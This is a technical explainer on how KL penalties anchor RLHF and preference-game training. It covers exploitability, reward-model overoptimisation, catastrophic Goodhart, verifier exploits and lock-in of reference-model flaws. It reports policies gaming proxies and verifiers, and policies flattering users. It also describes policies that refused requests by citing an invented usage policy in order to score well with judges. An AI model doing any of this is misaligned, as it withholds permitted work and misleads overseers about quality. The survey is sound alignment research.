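Win rates against a few opponents can show that a policy is far from a Nash equilibrium, but not that it is close to one. On a set of validation prompts, with PairRM as the judge, the Mistral model trained with both KL penalties beat the SPPO model 57% of the time. Both models had trained on PairRM's preferences, and SPPO aims for the Nash equilibrium of that game, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. The SPPO model's exploitability was therefore at least 0.07. The anchored model didn't lose to any of its three rivals, but a stronger opponent might beat it. Nobody can check every possible text response, and even an opponent trained to win would give only a lower bound on exploitability.

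AlpacaEval resembles the training game even less, because it uses a single fixed opponent and a judge other than the preference model that supplied the payoffs. Results against one opponent can be misleading. The summarisation policy trained only against the reference beat it 94% of the time, but lost to self-play 79% of the time and to RLHF 85%.

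## Does the anchor protect against reward exploitation?

Developers usually fit a proxy reward to responses from the reference or a similar model, so it should be most accurate on responses that the reference often gives. An anchored policy mostly stays among these, so it has less opportunity to find responses that the proxy overrates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this protection as the main purpose of the KL penalty in RLHF. How well it works depends heavily on how often the reference itself gives overrated responses.

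### A limit on how common an exploit can become

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an anchored policy gives a response at most exp(1/τ) times its probability under the reference, because the exponential in the fixed-point formula is at most exp(1/τ) and Z is at least 1. The same limit applies to a whole class of responses, such as every answer that ends with a certain phrase. If the reference produces some exploit with probability p, then

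anchored probability of the exploit ≤ p exp(1/τ)

If p is one in a million, the limit is about 2% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.05 the limit is 485, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1.

An exploit comes close to the limit only if nearly everything else scores zero. For a more typical case, suppose the reference gives an ordinary answer 99% of the time and a good answer 1% of the time, with proxy scores of 0 and 0.6. The one-in-a-million exploit scores 1 but is worthless to users. The anchored policy is then:

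| Anchor strength τ | Ordinary answer | Good answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 83.1% | 16.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 19.6% | 79.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.07 | 1.8% | 95.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 77.0% | 23.0% |
| 0.03 | under 0.1% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The average proxy score rises all the way down the table, from 0.01 to 0.99, but the share of good answers peaks near τ = 0.07 and then falls sharply. A developer who could see only the proxy score would have no reason to stop near τ = 0.07.

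If the preference model always prefers an exploit to ordinary responses, and ordinary responses tie with one another, the exploit's payoff in the preference game is exactly 0.5 higher than theirs, however common it becomes. The policy's odds of producing the exploit at equilibrium are therefore the reference's odds multiplied by exp[1/(2τ)]. This factor is 148 at τ = 0.1, about 22,000 at τ = 0.05, and more than 10^27 at τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used for summarisation. At that last value, an exploit that requires six tokens, each with a one-in-10,000 chance under the reference, would make up over 99% of responses. Real training may stop well before equilibrium, but then the protection comes from the short training and the anchor adds little.

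### The penalty as a guard against altered rewards

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, give a more general argument for protection. They imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action, where a negative Δ(a) raises the reward. The adversary can choose any amounts that satisfy

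Σ μ(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

The most harmful permitted alteration is Δ(a) = τ log[π(a)/μ(a)], which subtracts the most from the actions whose probability the policy has raised most relative to the reference. Its average under π is τ KL(π‖μ), which equals the penalty. The anchored payoff is therefore the lowest payoff the policy can earn under any permitted alteration, and the anchored optimum is the policy for which this worst-case payoff is highest.

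For example, if the reference chooses between two actions with equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and τ = 1, the anchored policy chooses the better action 73% of the time. The adversary's most harmful change lowers that action's reward by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, so both rewards become 0.62. When the policy is optimal, the most harmful change always gives every action the same reward, just as a player who randomises at a Nash equilibrium is indifferent between actions.

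The permitted set leaves out the most worrying kind of error. Brekelmans and colleagues note that the adversary has to balance reductions with increases. Suppose the proxy overrates one exploit by Δ and is right about everything else. The sum is then 1 + p[exp(Δ/τ) − 1], which is more than 1 for any positive Δ, so the guarantee does not apply as it stands. It can be extended by lowering the guaranteed payoff by

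τ log{1 + p[exp(Δ/τ) − 1]}

If an exploit has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model and is overrated by 1, the policy can lose only 0.002 at τ = 0.1, but 0.31 at τ = 0.05. The anchor offsets an overrating of up to about τ log(1/p), where p is the exploit's probability under the reference model, and the policy can lose roughly the excess.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that training has improved the policy. In the two-action example, both actions give the same reward under the altered rewards, so the reference also gets 0.62.

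### Rising and falling quality

With one player, weakening the anchor raises the policy's average true reward as long as the true reward and the proxy are positively correlated among the responses the policy now gives. This is because the derivative of average true reward with respect to 1/τ equals the covariance between the two rewards, taken over the policy's own responses. How well the rewards agree on responses the policy has stopped giving makes no difference. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) uses this result to study robots.

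The standard experiment on this is now several years old. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. As a GPT-3-style policy trained against a proxy, its gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve was close to

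gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. This peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores.

Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of various strengths. Whatever its strength, a penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from where the policy started but left the gold score unchanged, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

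Early stopping and anchoring might be equivalent, for the same reason that several rounds of resets equal one round with a weaker anchor. If each step of training without a penalty multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr), where r is the proxy score, and then rescales, t steps from the reference model lead to the anchored optimum with penalty strength τ = 1/(ηt). In that case the two methods produce the same policies, so neither can offer a better trade-off. Anchoring still has a practical advantage, because the policy stays at the optimum if training runs too long.

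Direct alignment methods train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that weakening the penalty in stages, with the reference fixed, did notably better than a constant penalty, so the path a policy takes during training can matter as well as how far it moves from the reference.

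Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against language-model judges. They saw no improvement in performance from a KL penalty and left it out by default. When the training judge scored without reasoning first, policies showed the familiar pattern of reward exploitation, in which their scores from that judge rose while their scores from a larger gold judge fell.

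Policies trained against reasoning judges also scored well with the gold judge, but they did so by refusing the request, citing an invented usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. One such policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons on a public benchmark. A gold model is itself a proxy, so experiments that rely on one can miss exploits that work on both the gold model and the training judge.

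### How much distance the data can support

If a penalty mainly limits a policy's distance from the reference, developers need to know how much distance to allow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates this distance to the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. In its model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy K nats from the reference can improve the average true reward by at most σ√(2K), however good the proxy is. With M comparisons, the improvement is also limited to σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)), even if every labelled response is relevant to every prompt.

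Moving the policy more than about log(1 + 2M) nats from the reference therefore adds no guaranteed benefit and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy. That limit is 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. If proxy scores are normally distributed under the reference with standard deviation s, the anchored policy's divergence is s²/(2τ²), so 300 times as much data justifies lowering τ by only about a quarter.

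Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on the square root of log M fitted the results closely, and much better than curves that grew with M or its square root. The theory predicts the form of the limit better than its exact value, because real responses aren't independent draws.

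### A proxy can be wrong close to the reference

All this assumes the proxy is accurate at least near the reference. Bakshi and Bose tested a case where it was often inaccurate there. Their simulated robots started from a policy cloned from recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner sampled 256 variations on the cloned policy's plan, weighted each in proportion to exp(score/τ), and carried out the first action of the weighted average. These weights are the anchored optimum when the sampled plans are the reference. The scores came from a reward model trained on comparisons between short clips.

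| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Learned reward, τ = 3 | Learned reward, τ = 0.01 | True reward, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

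(The figures are average true returns, so higher is better.)

A weak anchor lowered the true return in every row where the planner used the learned reward. In hopping, some of the loss came from the planner, because planning with the true reward at τ = 0.01 also did worse than the cloned policy. Exploitation wasn't universal, since on a window-opening task searching harder against the learned reward helped, regardless of how many labels the reward was trained on.

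The reward model trained on human labels did worst, although it matched 97% of the human comparisons held back for testing. With the weak anchor, the robot never opened the drawer in 20 attempts. Further tests suggested that the problem came from the 55 pairs of clips that the person could not tell apart. A planner that stays close to its reference mostly compares plans of similar quality, and the labels contained little information about such small differences. In another case, a reward model with 88% accuracy on held-back comparisons had a correlation of 0.07 with the true return across the planner's own proposals.

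Anchoring each step also doesn't keep the robot in familiar states. Small deviations add up until the robot reaches states the cloned policy never visited, where the reward model ranked plans less accurately in most of the exploited cases.

Bakshi and Bose had the most success when they checked the proxy on the planner's own behaviour. One method ranked 100 pairs of the planner's proposals by true return and used the results to set the anchor's strength. With a penalty other than KL, it kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. It was the safest method they tried, largely because it searched very little when the proxy was poor. Another method collected half of the 500 drawer labels from the planner's own behaviour, which raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834.

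### Rare but enormous errors

Even a very small KL divergence from the reference doesn't protect against some errors in the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues study proxies with *heavy-tailed* errors, where the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than exp(−kx) for every positive k. They prove that a policy can then reach any average proxy reward at any KL divergence above zero, with true quality no better than the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

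A policy can raise its proxy reward while staying close to the reference by making extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose the error in the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference, for any t above 1. Errors above t then average 2t. Now let the policy exceed t with probability 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities of responses above t or of those below it. This adds about 20 to the average proxy reward, however large t is. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats when t is 1,000 and 0.00015 when t is a million. The policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces a response with a huge score.

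No anchor strength fixes this, because Z, the reference's average of exp(score/τ), is infinite for every τ, so the anchored objective has no optimum. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is unbounded and errors are light-tailed and independent of it, true quality grows without limit as the anchor weakens.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would overrate. If a policy used the best input found 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by more than 13 nats and its average reward by less than 0.03. However, the errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the reassuring result for light tails may not apply to them. The result for heavy tails does not require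 independence. Kwa and colleagues also say that penalised training may not end at one of the policies in their proof, because the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

The theorem doesn't apply to a preference game because no response can score above 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy K nats from the reference can't raise its average payoff against a fixed opponent by more than √(K/2), so at 0.00015 nats the gain is less than 0.01. But the limit has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues note that if training caps only the average reward, the policy can still reach that cap through a few very large scores.

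Bounded payoffs don't prevent ordinary exploitation. Raising an exploit's probability from one in a million to certainty requires a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats from the reference model, and the policy will shift that far when the extra payoff exceeds 13.8τ.

### When correct answers and exploits score the same

Developers now often train models on mathematics and code using automatic checkers, called verifiers, that give a reward of 1 to answers they accept and 0 to the rest. A faulty verifier may accept a program that passes its tests but fails on other inputs, giving this exploit the same reward as a correct answer. An anchored policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for responses with equal rewards, so the ratio of exploits to correct answers doesn't change.

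Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) call this a filter in *Wrong the Same Way*. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 10% of the time and exploits the verifier 1% of the time. At every anchor strength, one in 11 accepted answers is an exploit. As the anchor weakens, correct answers approach 91% of all answers and exploits approach 9%. Exploits become about nine times as common, but the anchor keeps them from increasing relative to correct answers.

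Real training can depart from the filter because a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model without a penalty on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer per problem. Under the filter, exploits would have stayed at about 13% of accepted answers. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%, because training on the other problems, where that answer was rejected, made it rarer everywhere. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share averaged 16%, though results varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points on average.

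*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) bounds how far a policy trained with a KL penalty can move from the reference during training. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − a)/τ, where a is the reference's acceptance rate and τ is the penalty's coefficient. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of an exploit can't change by more than the square root of half that bound. This limit is weak, since guaranteeing a change of at most five percentage points requires a τ of 100 if the reference's answers pass half the time.

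The limit also applies equally to improvement and harm. Moya and colleagues prove that no method based only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer correct answers. Two worlds could have the same verifier and the same reference, but the accepted answers that are correct in one could be exploits in the other. Training would be identical in both, so any change that removed exploits in one would remove correct answers in the other. Adding a KL penalty wouldn't change this, because the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference.

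In practice, developers know something about the reference. If it learned from human solutions, they can expect its answers to exploit the verifier only rarely. They can use this knowledge by anchoring the policy to the reference, but how well the anchor protects against exploitation depends on how accurate the knowledge is.

The reference may be a poor guide if it has already learned to exploit the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured exploit rates on a set of programming problems. In one 7-billion-parameter coding model, the rate rose from 4% originally to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuned models commonly serve as references, and a penalty for moving away from the reference does not remove the exploits it already uses.

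In a more extreme case, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on equal numbers of correct answers and exploits, then trained it against a verifier that checked only the last two digits of each answer. After this training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. If the fine-tuned model had reproduced the even split in its data, an exact anchored optimum would have kept correct answers and exploits equally common, which is far better than 2.2% correct but still poor. When the researchers also checked a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and trained against the exploits they found, 95.2% of answers were correct.

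### How unlikely is an exploit under an imitation of people?

An anchor protects best when the reference imitates people who would never use the exploit. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that even this may not be enough. An imitator that has never seen people in a new situation is uncertain what they would do there, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.

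Closeness to an imitator doesn't ensure closeness to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The divergence of the people's policy from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent. Yet a trained policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the people.

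Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that averages over all computable hypotheses about people's behaviour, giving more weight to simpler ones. For any event that has not happened yet, each hypothesis has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts actions that maximise the proxy reward. No past data can distinguish the two, so if describing the event and the switch takes few extra bits, the counterpart's weight remains a substantial fraction of the original's.

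A policy can therefore behave like a person until something new happens and then pursue the proxy reward almost perfectly, with a total KL divergence of about those extra bits. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, which Cohen and colleagues show happens extremely slowly. This matters if near-perfect scores on the proxy require bad behaviour, which they consider plausible for very capable systems.

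They also looked for the effect in a real language model. A policy based on Mixtral, an open model, played a teacher, and a second copy of Mixtral played the student. The reward was how positive a small sentiment model rated the student's replies. The policy could move at most 10 or 20 nats from Mixtral over a whole conversation.

With 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and the short turns let the policy collect more rewards before the conversation ended. With 10 nats, the policy did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's transcripts to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

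The silence required little divergence from the reference because a language model tends to continue any simple pattern. Suppose each of the first three silent turns has a probability of 2% under the reference, and each of the next 20 has a probability of 90%. Staying silent throughout then adds up to 13.8 nats of KL divergence, with 11.7 from the first three turns and about 0.1 from each later one. A KL budget that looks tight when spread over hundreds of tokens can therefore allow a complete change of behaviour.

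Cohen and colleagues point out that 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that the teacher keeps answering with silence in even that share of real conversations. If they are right, the exploit was more likely under the reference model than in the human data. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, since Mixtral is only a rough approximation of the idealised imitator and silence is a harmless failure.

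Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which would give each action the lowest probability that it has under any reasonably plausible hypothesis about how people act. If one of those hypotheses is true, an action that people would never take gets a probability of zero, and no anchored policy can use it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder would be the probability that the system asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build such a reference for a language model.

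## Does the anchor lock in the reference model's flaws?

Suppose the reward is accurate but the reference model has a bad habit, such as giving outdated advice. How much of the habit remains after training depends on the anchor strength and on how strongly people object to the habit.

### One flawed response and one better response

Let the reference give a flawed response 95% of the time and a better one 5% of the time, and let 70% of people prefer the better one. In the preference game, the better response's payoff is higher by Δ = 0.2, whatever the opponent does. Against the flawed response, the two score 0.7 and 0.5, and against the better response they score 0.5 and 0.3. Taking logarithms of the odds formula gives

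log-odds of the better response = its log-odds under the reference + Δ/τ

The better response's log-odds under the reference are log(5/95), or −2.94. It becomes the more common response only when 0.2/τ exceeds 2.94, so τ must be below about 0.068.

| Anchor strength τ | Better response | Flawed response |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 72% |
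| 0.05 | 74% | 26% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

At Munos and colleagues' setting of τ = 0.008, the flawed response would appear less than once in a billion times at equilibrium.

The same τ anchors the policy less strongly in RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which is more than four times the payoff gap in the game. At τ = 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy gives the better response 99.6% of the time.

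There is also a general floor for any flaw when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the flaw has probability q under the reference, its weight in the fixed-point formula is q exp(payoff/τ), which is at least q. The normalising constant Z is at most exp(1/τ). Therefore

anchored probability of the flaw ≥ q exp(−1/τ)

For q = 95%, the floor is 35% at τ = 1, 0.6% at τ = 0.2 and about one in 23,000 at τ = 0.1. The true figure can be much higher, because a response always ties with itself in the preference game, so the better response's advantage is only 0.5 even if everyone prefers it. At τ = 0.1, the flawed response would still appear 11% of the time. The factor exp(1/τ) also sets the ceiling on how common an exploit can become, so weakening the anchor raises that ceiling by the same factor as it lowers the floor on flaws.

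The results above apply to flaws that people dislike. If people don't notice a flaw, Δ is zero and the flaw keeps its reference odds at every τ. If they like it, weakening the anchor makes it more common. Suppose the reference flatters the user 30% of the time and people prefer the flattering answer in 55% of comparisons. The anchored policy then flatters 41% of the time at τ = 0.1, and 98% of the time when the anchor is weakened to τ = 0.01.

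### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, judge the anchored policy by whether its answers to questions of taste vary as people's preferences do. By this standard, if people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, the model should recommend apples 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that meets this standard gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r is the reward. RLHF's optimum is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), so it generally differs from this policy even when the reward model is perfect. The two agree for every reward only if the reference μ is uniform and τ is 1.

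At τ = 1, RLHF multiplies people's odds by the reference's odds. If the reference recommends apples 79% of the time, the trained model does so 90% of the time. No other τ corrects this, because the reward also favours apples and training can only push their share above 79%. If the reference recommends oranges 1% of the time, the trained model does so 0.4% of the time, although 30% of people prefer them. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a minority preference practically disappears. They show that the reference's odds still affect the result if another divergence from the same general family replaces the KL divergence.

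Weakening the anchor doesn't preserve minority preferences either. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the model would recommend oranges about 0.02% of the time, because a small τ exaggerates the majority's preference. With no penalty, the model would always recommend the majority's choice, even if the majority were only 51%.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real references are by sampling pairs of responses from two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference gave one response nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length may explain this, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. This possibility weakens the result as evidence that the reference's opinions are lopsided. A long answer recommending oranges may be far less likely than a short one recommending apples,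 but there are many more long answers, and the total probability of all the answers recommending oranges is what matters to users.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with −log π(y), which amounts to an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly one. They prove that this is the only penalty that matches preferences for every reward, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum. It is also the same as anchoring to a uniform reference at τ = 1, and for text, a uniform reference writes gibberish. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with 7.2 under the ordinary KL penalty. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step.)

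They therefore apply the entropy bonus only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. The reference then determines which responses count as normal language, but no longer how common each should be. This reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, where zero would be a perfect match. The KL penalty still applies to good answers that the reference rarely produces.

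### Correct answers that stay rare

The same arithmetic applies when a question has several correct answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that training often reduces variety because the policy that maximizes the objective is narrow. Correct answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had relative to each other under the reference model, so an answer that was rare compared with the others stays rare at every τ. If their rewards differ slightly and the anchor is weak, the answer with the higher reward dominates. At τ = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the better answer by more than 10^43. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, make the same point about image generators.

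When all correct answers receive equal rewards, the phrase "designed to mode collapse" is an overstatement, because the optimal policy keeps those answers as varied as they were under the reference. Any further loss of variety must come from unequal rewards or from training that misses the optimum.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way training can miss the ideal policy, which gives wrong answers no probability and keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. A real network may be unable to represent that policy, so training has to compromise. Suppose the choice is between a varied policy that is right 99% of the time and 1 nat from the reference, and a repetitive one that is always right and 10 nats away. The repetitive policy gains 0.01 in reward and incurs 9τ more penalty, so it scores higher whenever the penalty weight τ is below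 about 0.001.

On open-ended prompts, the loss of variety can be modest. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with two standard algorithms, a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19, the number of distinct kinds of answer stayed near four, and variety in wording rose.

### When people want different things

So far, a single reward has represented everyone's preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study the case where people disagree. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses between two responses by a Bradley–Terry rule in which a parameter b sets how decisively people choose. A method's distortion is the best average utility that any policy within a given KL divergence of the reference can reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, so a distortion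 of 1 means the method's policy matches that best average.

For Nash learning, the distortion is never more than

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b))

which is about 2.5 at b = 5. No method can guarantee less if each person supplies only one comparison. RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this expression without a KL limit, but with one it can grow exponentially in b.

An example modeled on their proof shows why. Let b be 10, and let nearly everyone value response C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. One person in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If almost all the training comparisons involve C, the reward model scores A and B mainly by how often they beat C. Both nearly always lose, but B's few enthusiasts let it win 0.025% of the time, against 0.022% for A, so B gets the higher score. Without a KL limit this does no harm, because the policy chooses C. Now suppose the reference splits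 its probability between A and B and practically never gives C. A limit of 0.69 nats prevents the policy from switching to C but lets it choose freely between A and B. RLHF chooses B, whose average utility is 500 times lower than A's. A preference model would compare A and B directly and show that 73% of people prefer A.

The example depends on extreme data, in which C is at least 20,000 times as common as A or B even though the reference model almost never produces it. Developers more often collect comparisons between responses from the reference model or a similar one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do with that kind of data.

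The distortion guarantee for Nash learning still holds with a KL penalty of any strength, but it compares the policy only with policies at least as close to the reference model. If the reference model almost never gives a good answer, a policy can have a distortion of 1, the best possible value, and still serve everyone badly.

### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

The largest debate about lock-in concerns mathematics and code, where automatic verifiers supply the reward. Training starts from a base model, which is usually also the reference if there is one. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training lets a model solve new problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

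The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26% to 43%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. When the base models' rare correct answers were checked for lucky guesses, most of the problems examined had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

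They removed the KL term from all six algorithms in their controlled comparison, so an anchor can't have caused this there, even though it resembles lock-in by one. When they added a KL term with τ = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

In theory, a policy that reaches the anchored optimum on each problem separately shouldn't decline. If the base model solves a problem with probability w, the optimal policy's odds of solving it are w/(1 − w) times exp(1/τ), so its success rate is always higher. At τ = 0.1, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 rises to 96%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) therefore attributes the decline to training on small samples.

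Algorithms such as GRPO, a common choice for this training, draw a small group of answers to each problem and reward those that beat the group's average. If the base model is right 1% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and the model then learns almost nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same network, so the model may lose a rare correct solution before training reinforces it. In Zhou's experiments, anchoring only the problems that the base model rarely solved preserved its ability to solve them and improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO.

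Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves in a simplified model that following the exact gradient can reduce coverage only if different problems share strategies. Suppose one strategy always solves 60% of problems and another always solves a different 10%. The base model uses each half the time, and the penalty applies to the choice of strategy:

| Policy | Uses the first strategy | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
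|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Anchored, τ = 0.5 | 73% | 47% | 70% |
| Anchored, τ = 0.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 65% |

A stronger anchor preserves more coverage but lowers single-attempt accuracy somewhat. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can only trade one for the other, but Liu's model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it excludes learning new ones.

Later evidence shows that training doesn't have to reduce coverage. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal program specifications, starting from a fine-tuned version. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of problems and the starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The starting model may have had a tiny chance of solving those 33, but training made them solvable within a practical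 number of attempts.

The starting model matters even without a penalty, because training can reinforce only the answers it samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model has no successful example to learn from on problems where it never samples a correct answer, which are the problems where new reasoning would help most. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled pretraining experiments in which reinforcement learning mostly amplified behaviour already present in the pretraining data. Outside information can remove this limit. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts.

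### What published training recipes do with the penalty

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), most papers on RL post-training include a KL penalty. The main reasons for weakening or dropping it are faster learning and more exploration.

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, drops the penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour while staying close to the original, but a model that learns to reason at length moves far away anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model, which it describes as prone to reward exploitation, with a rule that checks the final answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues also left out the penalty because they saw no benefit from it.

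ProRL, a recipe described in the survey for long training runs, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference to a recent version of the policy. With a fixed reference, the penalty comes to dominate the objective after a few hundred steps and learning stalls. GARDO also resets its reference, and penalises only the roughly 10% of images whose rewards look least trustworthy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) changes the penalty's form. It leaves the model free to explore on some training problems and uses forward KL, or a related symmetric divergence, on those where the model should keep its existing abilities.

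Some developers may have changed the form of the penalty by accident. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty, intended as KL(π‖μ), may in effect be KL(μ‖π). That would change the shape of the optimal policy, but the relative odds of two answers with equal rewards would still be the same as under the reference model.

Since early stopping can have the same effect as an anchor, a flaw may also survive a short run that uses no penalty.

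### Tests that vary the anchor

A direct test of lock-in would give the reference model a known fault, such as sycophancy or a social bias, train policies at several anchor strengths, and measure how much of the fault remained. None of the experiments described above did this.

The closest test is a small task from GX-Chen and colleagues, who asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. The reference model had a known but harmless bias towards 1. Across several runs with τ between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one ended up giving a single answer, usually 1. The formula predicts that the odds would stay where the reference had them, so these runs were more biased than the optimum. With equal rewards, only the penalty opposes random drift towards one answer, and at these strengths it was probably too weak to prevent that drift.

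*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried stronger anchors, from 0.001 to 0.3, on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, where the original model's solutions were already varied, the model trained with the strongest anchor kept a diversity score of 0.93 and solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. Training that rehearsed correct solutions found along the way gave a diversity score of 0.56 and solved 80%. On the MathIR task, the model with the strongest anchor solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for rehearsal.

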